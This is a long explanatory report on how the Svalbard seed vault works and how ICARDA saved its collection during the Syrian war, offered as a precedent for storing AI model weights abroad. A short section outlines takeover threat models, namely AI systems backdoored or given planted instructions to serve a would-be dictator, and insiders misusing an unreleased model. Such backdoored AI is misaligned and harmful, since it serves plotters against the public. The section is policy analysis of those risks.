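# The Svalbard Global Seed Vault and ICARDA's 2015 withdrawal as a precedent for offsite reserves of AI models

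## What is the Svalbard seed vault, and why compare it with a store of AI models?

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault stores frozen crop seeds inside a mountain on Spitsbergen, the largest island in Norway's Arctic archipelago of Svalbard. Norway opened it in 2008 as a backup for the world's genebanks, the institutions that store seeds or other plant material and supply it to breeders and researchers. By October 2026 it held more than 1.4 million seed samples from over 130 genebanks, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026).

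The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) made the first withdrawal from the vault in the autumn of 2015, after the Syrian war had cut it off from its genebank near Aleppo. It took back duplicates of its own seeds, sowed them in Lebanon and Morocco to rebuild the collection, and later sent fresh duplicates back to Svalbard.

As with seeds, it might be worth keeping copies of AI models abroad in case the originals are lost. The threat would be political, since a ruler or faction that used AI to hold power permanently could also seize or destroy the models that other people might use to resist or replace it. Seeds and software differ, and it is an open question how much of the experience of seed banks applies to AI models.

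### What genebanks do

Genebanks count their holdings in accessions, which are distinct, numbered seed samples, such as a farmers' variety from a particular village or a wild grass related to wheat. Staff clean and dry the seed, seal it in airtight packets and freeze it. They also record where it came from and what anyone has since learned about it. The method works for species whose seeds survive drying and freezing, such as wheat, rice and lentils. Specialists call these seeds orthodox. Asdal and Guarino (2018), in *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, note that they stay alive in the cold for very long and predictable periods.

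Cold slows the ageing of seeds but doesn't stop it, so staff periodically germinate a few from each accession. When too few sprout, or when requests have depleted the stock, they regenerate the accession by sowing some of the remaining seeds and harvesting a larger, fresh supply. Regeneration takes land and labour, and it must be done carefully because neighbouring plots can cross-pollinate and a small sowing can lose some of the variation within a sample. Many genebanks therefore keep two stocks, an active collection for answering requests and a base collection for long-term storage.

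A genebank exists to supply seed to people who request it. A breeder looking for resistance to a new strain of rust, a fungal disease of wheat, might ask for several hundred accessions, grow them in infected plots and cross the survivors with a modern variety. If the genebank can no longer send seed, its collection is of no use to the breeder, even if every packet is intact.

Estimates of the number of genebanks range from "more than 850" on the Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* page to about 1,750 in Asdal and Guarino's article, presumably because the two define a genebank differently. Only about 130 hold more than 10,000 accessions each. Many of the dangers they face are mundane, such as a faulty freezer, which the Crop Trust, an international fund that helps pay for the vault and for major genebanks, says can put decades of work at risk. Other dangers are violent. Afghanistan and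 Iraq lost their genebanks completely, and a flood and then a fire struck the national genebank of the Philippines.

The usual precaution against losing an accession is a safety duplicate, a copy kept at another site. *Study to Assess the Feasibility of Establishing a Svalbard Arctic Seed Depository* (2004), by Noragric and the Nordic Gene Bank, explains that international standards from 1994 call for at least one duplicate of every unique accession, preferably in a different country. Norway's foreign and agriculture ministries commissioned the study before deciding whether to build the vault.

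A safety duplicate can sit in another working genebank, whose staff may test and regenerate it. Under the 2004 plan for the vault, however, the operator would neither test nor multiply the seeds, and the vault would supply them only when the material "had become unavailable from all other sources". Breeders who want an accession still have to ask the genebank that deposited it. The vault has no fields and no permanent staff on site, so a packet that leaves Svalbard is of little use to a breeder until an institution with land, trained people and cold storage has grown it into a stock large enough to share.

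### The vault in the mountain

The plan for a store in Svalbard was about twenty years old when Norway began to build. In 1984 the Nordic Gene Bank, now the Nordic Genetic Resource Center (NordGen), set up a backup of its own seeds in an abandoned coal mine outside Longyearbyen, the archipelago's main settlement. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *The History* page traces the idea of a worldwide store to that backup. Norway offered to host such a store at the end of the 1980s, but the offer failed.

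Noragric and Nordic Gene Bank give four reasons for the failure. Governments were still arguing over the legal status of crop seeds. The design relied on permafrost alone, at about −3.5 °C, when the standard for long-term storage was −18 °C or colder. Some people feared that Svalbard would be exposed to military action in the Cold War. And no institution or fund existed to pay the running costs. Scientists had hardly disputed the need for a backup or the merits of the site. The obstacles were mostly legal and political, and a store of AI models could face similar ones even if the engineering looks easy.

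By 2004 the study's committee, chaired by the seed conservationist Cary Fowler, judged that all four obstacles were gone. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, came into force that year and created a legal framework for exchanging crop seeds. The Crop Trust was being set up to provide funding. Refrigeration would cool the store to −18 °C, with the permafrost as a backup. Within weeks of receiving the study, Norway agreed to pay for construction, and the vault opened on 26 February 2008.

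The seeds lie in three caverns at the end of a tunnel about 100 metres long. Cooling machinery keeps the air at −18 °C. If it failed, the vault would warm slowly, leaving time for repairs, and the frozen rock would keep it well below zero. The 2004 committee calculated that a store of its own design, which was closer to the surface, would take weeks to warm in summer and months in winter, and would get no warmer than about −3.5 °C.

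According to NordGen, the vault cost about EUR 8.3 million to build and costs about EUR 1 million a year to run. Norway later spent roughly EUR 20 million, more than twice the construction cost, on an upgrade that included waterproofing the entrance tunnel.

Norway owns the vault, and its agriculture ministry has overall responsibility for it. Statsbygg, the agency for state-owned buildings, monitors the site. NordGen, headquartered in Sweden, deals with the depositors and sends staff north when the vault opens for deliveries, normally three times a year. The Crop Trust pays part of the operating costs and helps some genebanks pack and ship their seeds. Depositors pay nothing for storage and still own their seeds, which are kept in sealed boxes that only they may take back.

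Twenty-one genebanks sent more than 16,000 samples in the delivery of 13 October 2026, including 773 from Ukraine, its first since 2022. The vault has room for 4.5 million samples, averaging about 500 seeds each. However, the number of packets is a poor measure of coverage. Asdal and Guarino cite a 2013 review which estimated that the vault held duplicates of about a third of the distinct samples in the world's genebanks, across 156 groups of related crops. They add in their 2018 article that China and India were under-represented. The vault has grown a good deal since then, but it has never held duplicates of everything in the world's genebanks.

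The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's value lies much more in restoring individual collections after a war, a natural disaster, mismanagement or a change of policy than in recovery from a global catastrophe, according to its *Purpose, operations and organisation* page. The page says the vault might also have a role after such a catastrophe, which is the use suggested by journalists' nickname for it, the "doomsday vault". The loss of ICARDA's genebank was a smaller event, in which one institution was in trouble while the rest of the world's seed system still worked and could help.

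### ICARDA and the seeds of the Fertile Crescent

ICARDA belongs to CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, and works on farming in dry regions. Its main crops are wheat, barley, lentil, chickpea, faba bean and forage plants for livestock. Its planners first meant to put it in Lebanon, but civil war broke out there in 1975. Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, then offered free land south of Aleppo, and in 1977 ICARDA set up its headquarters there, at Tel Hadya. It stayed until war in Syria drove it out more than three decades later.

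Tel Hadya was a good base for collecting seeds. Northern Syria is part of the Fertile Crescent, which runs from the eastern Mediterranean coast through south-eastern Turkey to Iraq and western Iran. People first domesticated wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas in this region about ten thousand years ago, and wild relatives of these crops still grow there. Farmers there also kept landraces, local varieties that generations of seed-saving had adapted to the soils, droughts and diseases of a particular district.

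Modern varieties descend from a fairly narrow selection of all this, so breeders go back to landraces and wild relatives for traits that the selection left out, such as heat and drought tolerance. Collectors cannot always gather the same seed again. If farmers in a valley have switched to commercial seed, or grazing has destroyed a stand of wild barley, the packet in the genebank may be the last of its kind. ICARDA had taken this risk seriously, and Asdal and Guarino list it among four international centres that had each deposited more than 100,000 samples in Svalbard.

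### Model weights and entrenchment

The AI models behind chatbots and software agents are very large mathematical functions. A developer trains one by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside the function, a little at a time, until its outputs come close to what the developer wants. The finished numbers are called the model's weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on models whose weights are public, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned.

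A model's weights are numbers stored in files. Alone they do nothing, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Anyone who also has the architecture, the design that fixes how the numbers combine, can run or adapt the model with very little computing compared with training it, though the largest models still need expensive specialised chips. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a security study by Nevo and colleagues that singles out weights for protection because so many costly inputs go into them, including computing power and processed data. In some cases, a thief who had the weights could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

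A set of weights is therefore a little like an accession. It is small relative to the effort that went into producing it, and it does nothing until someone supplies what it needs to work. But a computer can copy weights exactly, any number of times, so they need no equivalent of regeneration. Unlike a stolen packet of lentils, a stolen copy of a powerful model might also endanger people.

The reason for wanting such a store is that AI could help a would-be dictator take power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers to obey and officials to administer, and many regimes have ended when they refused. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this dependence would end if AI systems loyal to a dictator could perform the key functions of the state. For example, plotters might gain control of an automated army through a hidden backdoor or through instructions that insiders had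 planted. In the extreme, almost all power in the world could end up with one country, one company or even one person. The paper cites a separate study by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power.

The plot might also start inside an AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their firm's next model before anyone outside has seen it. With too little oversight, some of them begin to use it to gain power for themselves. They would need very few conspirators, whereas an ordinary coup needs many, any of whom may talk or lose their nerve. No coup of this kind has happened, so the case rests on reasoning about scenarios, and people may reasonably disagree about how likely they are.

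After seizing power, a ruler or group may try to entrench itself, which means making its hold on power very hard to undo. A group entrenched in one country would have good reason to keep the strongest AI models for itself, and to delete, alter or lock away any that a court, an opposition movement or a government in exile might use. Its opponents could try to train a new model, but the group might also control the chips, data and skilled staff they would need.

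An offsite reserve keeps copies where whatever destroys or seizes the originals should not reach them. If a reserve of AI models existed abroad, people beyond the group's control could use a capable model without training one first. They might use it to investigate the takeover, defend their networks, or run public services after a restoration. The reserve would preserve a means of reversing the takeover, but it would not remove anyone from office. Copies that were never renewed would also fall further behind the ruler's models each year.

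One objection to a reserve of AI models is that each additional store is another place to steal from. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that insiders or outsiders who copied a model out of a company could try to seize power themselves. The other objection is that the depositor might lose its independence. ICARDA remained independent and could ask for its own seeds after the war cut it off from a site. But if the group that the reserve was meant to guard against controlled an AI company or ministry, it could request that organisation's copies and misuse them.

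### Earlier comparisons with the vault

No one appears to have published a comparison between the seed vault and a store of model weights kept as a safeguard against entrenchment, so the comparison has to rest on argument. People have used the vault as a pattern for other kinds of digital storage. The BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* describes a data archive, inspired by the seed vault and a few hundred metres from it, that holds material from the software platform GitHub. Belshaw's *The time to prepare is now* quotes a proposal from the blog Interconnected to put a snapshot of the internet somewhere equally safe, as a stock of training data from before contamination gets worse. Separately, heise online's *Humanity's Memory* reports that the Internet Archive's new Swiss foundation plans to preserve AI models themselves as a historical record, so that people can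 later understand how algorithms shaped society.

The closest precedent is Termites' *Epistemic Svalbard* (2026), an essay on a little-known website, written with the AI model Claude. It proposes "a Svalbard for AI critical capacity", meaning dated records of what today's models will say. If the organisations that control training later narrowed what models would discuss, the records would prove it. The essay acknowledges a weakness in this plan, which is that nobody can regrow a model from its old answers the way they can grow a plant from a stored seed. A reserve of model weights would avoid this weakness, provided someone had also kept the software and could find the chips to run the model.

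## Who owns the seeds in the vault, and who can take them out?

Before a genebank sends seeds to Svalbard, it signs the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's standard *Deposit Agreement*, which NordGen signs on the ministry's behalf. By the end of 2025, 141 institutions had signed and 131 had sent seeds, according to NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025*. The current wording dates from January 2013, but ICARDA began depositing in 2008 under an older version. *Faults in the vault*, a critical article that the campaign group GRAIN published on the day the vault opened, shows that depositors controlled access to their seeds under that version too.

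### Ownership and the right to withdraw

Under clause 5.1, a deposit has "no effect whatsoever" on property rights in the seeds, and neither the ministry nor NordGen acquires any. The depositor keeps the rights it had, whether it owned the seeds or, like ICARDA, held them on behalf of others.

Clause 3.3 lets the depositor withdraw any or all of its material at any time. To do so, the depositor gives written notice listing the boxes it wants, and the ministry must return them within a year. Each box holds about 340 samples on average. The depositor pays for packing and freight unless the two sides agree otherwise. It must also obtain the export and import papers, though the ministry must do its best to supply supporting documents.

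The depositor doesn't have to give a reason for a withdrawal, and the contract does not repeat the 2004 plan's condition that the seeds be unavailable elsewhere. Withdrawals can be routine. According to its own records, NordGen took out three of its barley accessions in 2014 to regenerate them, and the Swiss genebank Agroscope later did the same with seven accessions of rye. ICARDA's 2015 withdrawal was therefore the first after the loss of a genebank, but not the first overall.

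Under Clause 4.1, the ministry may hand material only to the depositor, its successor in title (a body that has taken over its legal rights, for instance after a merger) or someone the depositor names. Even the country where a collector first gathered the seed cannot claim it from Svalbard. The contract gives Norway no power to release seeds in an emergency, even if the depositor no longer exists and has no successor. It also does not set out how the ministry should check that whoever signs a withdrawal notice is authorized to act for the depositor, which would matter a great deal if someone had taken over the depositor by force.

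Genebanks call this arrangement a black-box deposit. The seeds stay in sealed envelopes inside sealed boxes, and the host opens them only if the depositor agrees. Each depositor still supplies an inventory listing the species, accession number, country of origin and number of seeds for every sample, and NordGen publishes basic data from it in an online catalogue. Staff at Longyearbyen airport X-ray the boxes to make sure they contain only seeds.

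When something goes wrong with a box, the host has to involve its owner. In 2025 a box from ICRISAT, a crop research centre in India, broke on its way to Svalbard. NordGen and ICRISAT checked the contents and found four samples missing, which ICRISAT agreed to replace. In 2023 NordGen reviewed its own deposits and found that 12 accessions listed in the catalogue had never been in the boxes. A host that keeps boxes shut has to largely trust the depositor's list. Likewise, a host storing encrypted AI models could confirm that the files had not changed since they arrived, but not that they had ever been complete.

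### A further copy of something already shared

Clause 3.1 limits deposits to seeds that matter for food security and sustainable agriculture and that, as far as the depositor knows, are not already in the vault. A duplicate must also already exist in another suitable genebank, and the material must be available to other people for conservation and use.

NordGen states both conditions in its guidance for new depositors. The first duplicate must be stored at another location, so the Svalbard sample is at least the third copy. Depositors must also supply samples from their own stocks for breeding, research and education, on terms similar to those of the Plant Treaty, and must be able to grow new seed when those stocks run low.

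So while the world's genebanks are working normally, the sealed boxes do not stop anyone from getting the same seeds elsewhere. A thief who broke into the vault would get material that its owners already give to researchers, and a fire there would not normally destroy the last copy of any seed sample.

A reserve of AI models might have neither of these advantages. If it adopted the vault's rule on availability, it would have to refuse any model whose developer keeps the weights secret. If it dropped the rule, it would hold models that outsiders could not get elsewhere, which would make theft more rewarding and the choice of who may withdraw them more important. The vault's simple rule that only the depositor has access works partly because so little is at stake in normal times.

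The ministry or NordGen may waive any of the host's conditions in writing, and the ministry has given special permission for wild orchid seeds from Myanmar and for seeds of Svalbard's own wild plants. The Plant Treaty's secretariat describes the rules on access a little differently from NordGen, saying that the vault takes seeds shared under the treaty and seeds that originated in the depositor's own country. A national genebank can therefore deposit native crops that fall outside the treaty's sharing system. It must still make them available, but the contract requires this only "in compliance with national laws", which leaves governments some room to restrict access.

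Individuals cannot deposit seeds in the vault. NordGen's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises them to approach a national genebank. It also says that Norwegian and European law keeps genetically modified seeds out. International centres had supplied about 55 per cent of the samples in the vault at the end of 2025, national genebanks and universities about 40 per cent, and regional genebanks and non-governmental organisations nearly all the rest. One private company had deposited seven samples, in cooperation with the government of Singapore, according to NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2024*.

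### What the depositor must do, and what Norway does not promise

Storage is free, but the depositor does most of the work. Under the contract's annex, seeds should be clean, highly viable and likely to keep germinating adequately for at least ten years. If possible, a sample should contain at least 500 viable seeds for a genetically varied accession, or 300 for a uniform one, and enough to regenerate the accession three times. The depositor dries the seeds and seals them in foil packets, then pays to send them to Norway unless a third party such as the Crop Trust covers the cost.

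Clause 4.2 also makes the depositor responsible for checking whether the seeds are still alive. Åsmund Asdal, NordGen's coordinator for the vault, explained in a 2025 article that because the boxes stay shut, a genebank normally tests seeds from the same harvest in its own collection and infers the condition of those in Svalbard. When an accession has aged too far, the genebank grows fresh seed from it and sends some to Svalbard. A depositor may also leave separate boxes of test seeds, which it can recall without disturbing the main deposit, but only nine genebanks had done so by the end of 2025.

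This system assumes that the home genebank is still working. A depositor that loses its own collection also loses the seeds it used to judge the condition of those in the vault. Unless it left test samples, it may have to withdraw a box to learn which seeds are still alive. Parts of the vault's collection are also getting old, according to NordGen, which warned in its 2025 report that replacing them would be crucial in the coming years.

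Norway agrees to keep the seeds cold to international standards and to return them on request. If they are damaged, clause 6 makes the ministry liable only for negligence or deliberate wrongdoing by its own people. Even then, it owes at most the cost of packing and shipping new samples, not the cost of growing them. A depositor with healthy stocks at home could send replacements and would lose little, but one that had lost all its other copies would have nothing to ship.

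Under clause 4.4, Norway may also terminate a deposit if the depositor breaks the terms, or on one year's written notice if a change in vault or Norwegian government policy requires it. The ministry would then pay to return the boxes. The agreement runs for ten years and renews for another ten unless either side gives notice at least six months before the period ends. The agreement doesn't specify who would pay to return the boxes if Norway declined to renew.

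A depositor that objected would have limited legal recourse. Disputes go to arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, and Norwegian law governs the contract. Only a Norwegian court could enforce an award against the ministry. The agreement also creates no rights or obligations under international law (clause 7.3), so a government whose genebank had deposited seeds could not treat a breach of the contract as a breach of a treaty.

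Norway has good reasons to want these terms, since it charges nothing and holds more than a million samples that it cannot inspect. The terms are also tolerable for seeds, because a genebank given a year's notice would normally have two other copies and time to find another host. A reserve of AI models meant to guard against a dictator would need firmer terms. The copies abroad might be the only ones left outside the dictator's control, and the dictator could pressure the host government to change its policy. Under a clause like 4.4, the host would then return the models to the depositor, which the dictator might also control by then.

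### The Plant Treaty and collections held in trust

The deposit agreement sets out the obligations between Norway and a depositor. Many depositors also have obligations to everyone else under the Plant Treaty, which created a common pool of crop seeds called the Multilateral System. The pool covers 35 crops and 29 genera of forage plants, according to SGRP's *Booklet of CGIAR Centre Policy Instruments, Guidelines and Statements on Genetic Resources* (2010), a collection of legal texts from CGIAR's genetic resources programme.

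Anyone who takes seed from the pool signs a standard contract. The provider must supply the seed quickly, free or at minimal cost, for research, breeding and training in food and agriculture. In return, the recipient may not claim patents or other rights that would limit access to the seed in the form received. A company may protect a new variety it breeds from the seed, but if it stops others from using that variety for further research and breeding, it must pay a fixed percentage of its sales into a fund under the treaty.

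ICARDA's position depends on Article 15 of the treaty, which covers the collections of CGIAR's international centres. The text published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, recognises that the centres hold these seeds in trust and calls on them to sign agreements with the Governing Body, the assembly of the treaty's member states. Eleven centres, including ICARDA, did so on 16 October 2006.

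A trustee looks after property for someone else's benefit. The centres' 1994 agreements with FAO made the international community, "in particular the developing countries", the beneficiary and provided that a centre "shall not claim legal ownership" of the seeds. SGRP's booklet gives the general view that the 2006 agreements replaced the 1994 ones, though strictly the 1994 agreements were still legally in force in 2010. NordGen's description of the depositor as the owner is therefore slightly imprecise in ICARDA's case. Only ICARDA could remove its boxes from Svalbard, but it could not treat the contents as private property.

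The 2006 agreements give this trust some practical force. The treaty's secretary may enter a centre's facilities at any time and inspect its work on the collection, and the Governing Body may give the centre policy guidance. In many cases, a country where collectors gathered a seed can have a sample on demand without signing the usual contract. The parties also meant the arrangement to be permanent. If events beyond its control force a centre to withdraw, it must consult the Governing Body about other ways to maintain the collection, if possible at another CGIAR centre.

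If an event threatens a centre's collection, as the war in Syria threatened ICARDA's, the treaty's secretary must help to evacuate or transfer it "to the extent possible", but only with the host country's approval. The earlier agreements, from 1994, promised FAO's help without mentioning approval. A treaty on AI models that copied the newer rule would let a government veto the evacuation of models from its territory, which is a strong reason to place copies abroad before a crisis.

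The CGIAR centres' exclusive right to withdraw their seeds comes with an international duty to share them. An AI company that deposited its weights would have no such duty unless a contract or law imposed one. Without one, it could withdraw its models and sell them, delete them or use them in secret.

The treaty's institutions have much less authority over the vault than over the centres. The Governing Body endorsed the vault in 2007 and receives a report on it from Norway every two years, most recently at its meeting in Lima, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 26 November 2025* (2025) notes. The Governing Body's chair also leads the vault's International Advisory Panel, which can advise the partners but cannot overrule them. The panel has seven members and normally meets at least every other year. After inspecting the vault in February 2025, it called the handling and storage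 of the boxes exemplary and recommended a clearer process for telling depositors when seeds need replacing.

### Objections to the vault's governance

In a 2008 article, GRAIN argued that Norway could be trusted with the vault for the time being, but that its policies could change and the agreements lasted only ten years. It also argued that because the CGIAR centres would deposit most of the seeds, they would control most of the access, and farmers, whose ancestors had bred the varieties, would have almost none. GRAIN also objected that Norway would share decisions with the Crop Trust, which it described as a private entity with strong corporate funding.

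Other groups doubted the value of frozen storage itself. Common Dreams' *NGOs Wary of Doomsday Seed Vault* (2008) reports that two Indian organisations, the GREEN Foundation and the Deccan Development Society, believe crop diversity is safest in farmers' fields. Unlike frozen seeds, plants there keep adapting to a changing environment.

Cary Fowler, who had chaired the feasibility study and by then headed the Crop Trust, replied in the same report that the criticism "seriously misrepresents the purpose and workings" of the vault. Fowler pointed out that more than 165 countries had welcomed it and that governments and non-governmental seed savers were already using it, while corporations were not. He considered frozen storage in genebanks and growing crops in farmers' fields complementary. GRAIN later clarified that it had not meant to suggest a conspiracy between the vault, the Crop Trust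 and seed companies. It was concerned that a few companies had come to dominate plant breeding, which made control over any genebank's material important even when everyone had good intentions.

GRAIN read the contract correctly on termination, and the 2013 revision kept both the ten-year term and Norway's right to end a deposit after a change of policy. GRAIN's description of the vault as mostly CGIAR's "private stash" is less accurate now. At the time, GRAIN counted 19 registered depositors, only three of them national seed banks from developing countries. There are now more than 130, and many of the new depositors are from poorer countries, though international centres still account for over half the samples. Farmers remain outside the formal structure. Members of the advisory panel that met in 2025 came mainly from genebanks, research institutes and government, with one from an agroecology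 coalition and none from a farmers' organisation.

*Pro-GMO multinationals indirectly manage the Svalbard seed bank* (Meshaka, 2024), published by the French watchdog Inf'OGM, lists the seed and chemical companies Syngenta, Bayer and Dupont-Pioneer among the Crop Trust's donors. Meshaka also notes that a former senior figure at the French seed company Limagrain sat on the Trust's board. Meshaka fears that such companies could influence which seeds the vault conserves, or gain access to the seeds, sequence their genes and patent useful traits.

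The deposit agreement makes the second fear hard to sustain about Svalbard. A donor to the Crop Trust has no right to open a box, and Meshaka acknowledges that the seeds can go back only to their depositors. The Crop Trust doesn't run the vault either. According to NordGen (2017), the agreement that the three partners signed in March 2007 made NordGen's predecessor responsible for management and operations. NordGen still has that role under a successor agreement due to end in mid-2027.

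Money may have more influence over what enters the vault. *Seeds remain depositors' property*, a Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food web page last updated in 2015, describes the vault as fully funded by the government. According to Asdal's more recent account, however, the three partners share the management costs, with the ministry and the Crop Trust paying the larger shares. NordGen credits the Crop Trust's and the Plant Treaty's projects for poorer genebanks with much of the recent growth, including 38 new depositors between 2023 and 2025. Whoever chooses which genebanks to support therefore helps decide whose seeds have a backup. But much of the money in recent years has come from governments. Norway paid for the largest of the Crop Trust's projects and Germany for another.

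The dispute over patents is mostly about the Multilateral System. Via Campesina, an international farmers' movement that Meshaka quotes, argues that the standard contracts let companies obtain seeds collected from farmers' fields and use them to breed varieties that they then protect. Companies can request these seeds from an ordinary genebank, whether or not Svalbard holds a duplicate. The vault is involved only because it asks its depositors to share seeds on similar terms. The National Biodiversity Centre of Bhutan reported that many developing countries and civil society groups opposed a revised standard contract at the Governing Body's meeting in Lima in November 2025, because they thought it could weaken countries' rights over their seeds and favour large agribusinesses. The meeting postponed reform of the Multilateral System until the next session.

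## How did ICARDA's seeds leave Aleppo before the genebank was lost?

ICARDA's genebank at Tel Hadya opened in 1985, and its staff began duplicating the collection that year, according to Syria Direct's *Seeds of Syria* (2022). They did this routinely for the next quarter of a century. ICARDA had more than 100,000 samples in Svalbard by March 2011, when war broke out in Syria.

The staff got seeds out for almost three more years, sending 14,363 further samples to Svalbard in three shipments in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and nearly as many to Turkey. The cold store at Tel Hadya was still running in September 2015, when ICARDA asked for its seeds back from Svalbard.

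People from ICARDA, NordGen and the Crop Trust who had taken part in the rescue published a joint account of it in 2020, which the Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020) summarises. Press reports differ from the joint account on several dates. The dates below follow the joint account because it draws on the genebanks' own databases.

### Copies made in peacetime

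By ICARDA's count, 116,476 samples from Tel Hadya reached Svalbard between 2008 and 2014. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* (2017) gives the number as 116,484. About 88 per cent of these samples had left Syria before the war, covering roughly 72 per cent of the 141,052 accessions at Tel Hadya. Wartime shipments raised that share to 83 per cent.

ICARDA had not been preparing for a war when it sent copies of its seeds abroad. Mahmoud Solh, its director general at the time, told Holden (2015) that the copies were a precaution against fires, earthquakes and other natural disasters, and that Syria had seemed stable and safe. In *Saving Syria's seed bank* (Kawabata, 2020), Zakaria Kehel, who later ran ICARDA's genebank operations, describes the copies as "like an insurance policy" and says that political instability was not the particular reason for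 the 2008 deposits.

So most of the seeds were abroad before anyone had a motive to stop the shipments. If an AI company waited for signs of a coup before copying its models abroad, the plotters might already be watching for such transfers. Files can be sent much faster than seeds, but someone must still be free to send them. A company that had stored copies abroad for years, perhaps only as protection against a data centre fire, would face this problem only with its newest model.

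### The seeds that had no copy abroad

Some of the collection existed only at Tel Hadya when the war began. *Genebank Saved From Syrian Civil War* (Wade, 2015) reports that Ahmed Amri, ICARDA's head of genetic resources, worried more about a long power cut than about bombs, because the cold rooms would warm and the seeds would be ruined. The station had generators, but fuel might run out or soldiers might take them.

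Solh said that about 87 per cent of the collection already had a duplicate in another country, counting ordinary genebanks as well as Svalbard. The number of accessions without a duplicate abroad is uncertain. Solh told Holden it was about 28,000, and Wade reports more than 20,000, but 13 per cent of the collection would be only about 18,000.

ICARDA set out to copy all of these within three months. Staff drove the packets out of northern Syria on back roads, half to Turkey and half to Lebanon, with help from both governments. Turkey's agriculture minister went to the border to escort the seeds across. Lebanon, where ICARDA already had a research station at Terbol in the Bekaa Valley, made much less fuss.

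The joint account records 13,939 accessions sent to Turkey, none of which had a duplicate in Svalbard or any other genebank. Turkey's national genebank took them as an emergency black-box deposit. Solh's higher figure of 28,000 is probably right, since 13,939 is almost exactly half of it. If so, the share already copied in March 2011 was nearer 80 per cent than 87. It is less clear when the seeds travelled. Holden's article mentions both the three-month target and a transport in December 2012, so at least part of the transfer may have taken far longer than planned.

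Driving these accessions to the border protected them more than any later flight to the Arctic, because ICARDA had no other seeds of them and one generator failure could have destroyed them. Most of what ICARDA sent to Svalbard during the war presumably had another copy already, as the vault's rules require.

### Tel Hadya under armed groups

The fighting began in the south of the country and reached Aleppo in the summer of 2012. In June an armed group raided the station and stole about 100 vehicles, according to Resilience's *How a Syrian Genebank Secured Over 100,000 Seeds During Wartime* (2019). In September, Solh told Nature Middle East (2012) that ICARDA had lost about 120 trucks and cars, as well as computers and air conditioners, in several raids.

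The looters did not touch the genebank. Solh suggested that they wanted equipment they could use or easily sell, not seeds. A faction that seized an AI company's offices would be much less likely to overlook the model weights.

ICARDA withdrew its foreign staff that summer. The genebank's international scientists went to Tunisia in July, according to CGIAR's *ICARDA Genebank Review 2016* (2017), and other staff moved to Jordan, Lebanon and elsewhere. Before they left, they backed up the centre's research and financial records outside Syria. Staff also moved the most valuable equipment from Tel Hadya into the Aleppo flats that the foreigners were vacating.

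In November 2012, a video posted on YouTube showed armed men in front of the headquarters. The Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *FSA takes over ICARDA buildings* (2012) identified them as fighters of the Free Syrian Army, a loose alliance of rebel groups, who announced that they had "liberated" ICARDA. In *Locating ICARDA*, the historian Courtney Fullilove notes that the men treated the institute as a captured stronghold of President Bashar al-Assad. ICARDA was an international body, but Assad's father had given it the land and it had worked closely with the government for decades. The Islamist groups Jabhat al-Nusra and Ahrar al-Sham later occupied the site.

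The rebels asked ICARDA for money to guard the buildings, but it refused and they settled for food. *Syria's ICARDA falls to rebels, but research goes on* (2014), a report by the news site SciDev.Net, describes an unwritten deal in which local technicians kept farming the station's fields and the fighters took much of the harvest. This suited ICARDA, which wanted only to measure the crops and feared that the research farm would be ruined if it lay fallow. Solh later told Holden that the two sides had agreed the fighters would get half the produce, but that they took more.

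Solh stressed that this was a local arrangement and that ICARDA had no official agreement with any rebel group. The arrangement was fragile because the groups kept changing, and one group's promise did not bind the next. Some of the fighters were farmers from nearby villages who had once run field trials with ICARDA and knew its work. One rebel, who declined to be named, told SciDev.Net that the group understood the value of research and would not have asked for crops if conditions in the city had been less desperate.

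Fullilove's account is bleaker and says that ICARDA had abandoned its field trials within months of the first raids. Solh had reason to reassure donors, but also gave details that are hard to reconcile with abandonment, including 630 hectares planted with cereals and legumes. Most likely, farming and a few long-term trials continued while most of the research stopped.

### The staff who stayed

About 50 Syrian employees remained by early 2015, down from about 100 the previous May. The genebank team in Syria had only 12 members, according to The Local's *Syria genebank sends seeds to Svalbard* (2014). They had to maintain the collection, fill what requests they could and prepare duplicates for shipment while the front lines moved around them.

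The cold rooms needed about 5,000 litres of diesel a week. Ali Shehadeh, a legume specialist with 28 years at ICARDA, had to find it from an office in Aleppo, where fuel was scarce. He also organised many of the seed shipments from there. Resilience reports that the half-hour drive between the city and Tel Hadya could now take almost 40 hours because drivers had to avoid the militias' checkpoints. Most of the people who kept the station running lived in nearby villages. Syria Direct reports that even they had to negotiate their way in each day.

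Kidnappers twice took the manager of the Tel Hadya station and the head of the Aleppo group, and both returned safely each time. One group seized a Syrian colleague, a vet who was moving ICARDA's sheep and goats to Damascus. The group later released the vet, but by April 2015 ICARDA no longer knew where the vet was.

In March 2015 the Gregor Mendel Foundation in Germany gave its innovation prize to Solh and the genebank team. At the ceremony in Berlin, Solh credited the staff in Syria, who had kept the genebank running and secured the collection (Bramel, 2015, *The Gregor Mendel Foundation Honors ICARDA*). The rescue depended on people who knew which packets to send and were willing to keep coming to work.

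### Three wartime shipments to Svalbard

To prepare a shipment, the team at Tel Hadya selected and packaged the seeds and wrote up their records. The boxes then went to Aleppo for testing and certification, on to Damascus, and from there by air courier to Svalbard, according to New Lines Magazine's *From Syria to Lebanon, Saving the Seeds That Could Save Humanity*. Solh told Holden about other routes, by road to the port of Latakia and then by sea, or through Damascus to Lebanon. The main roads were too dangerous to use.

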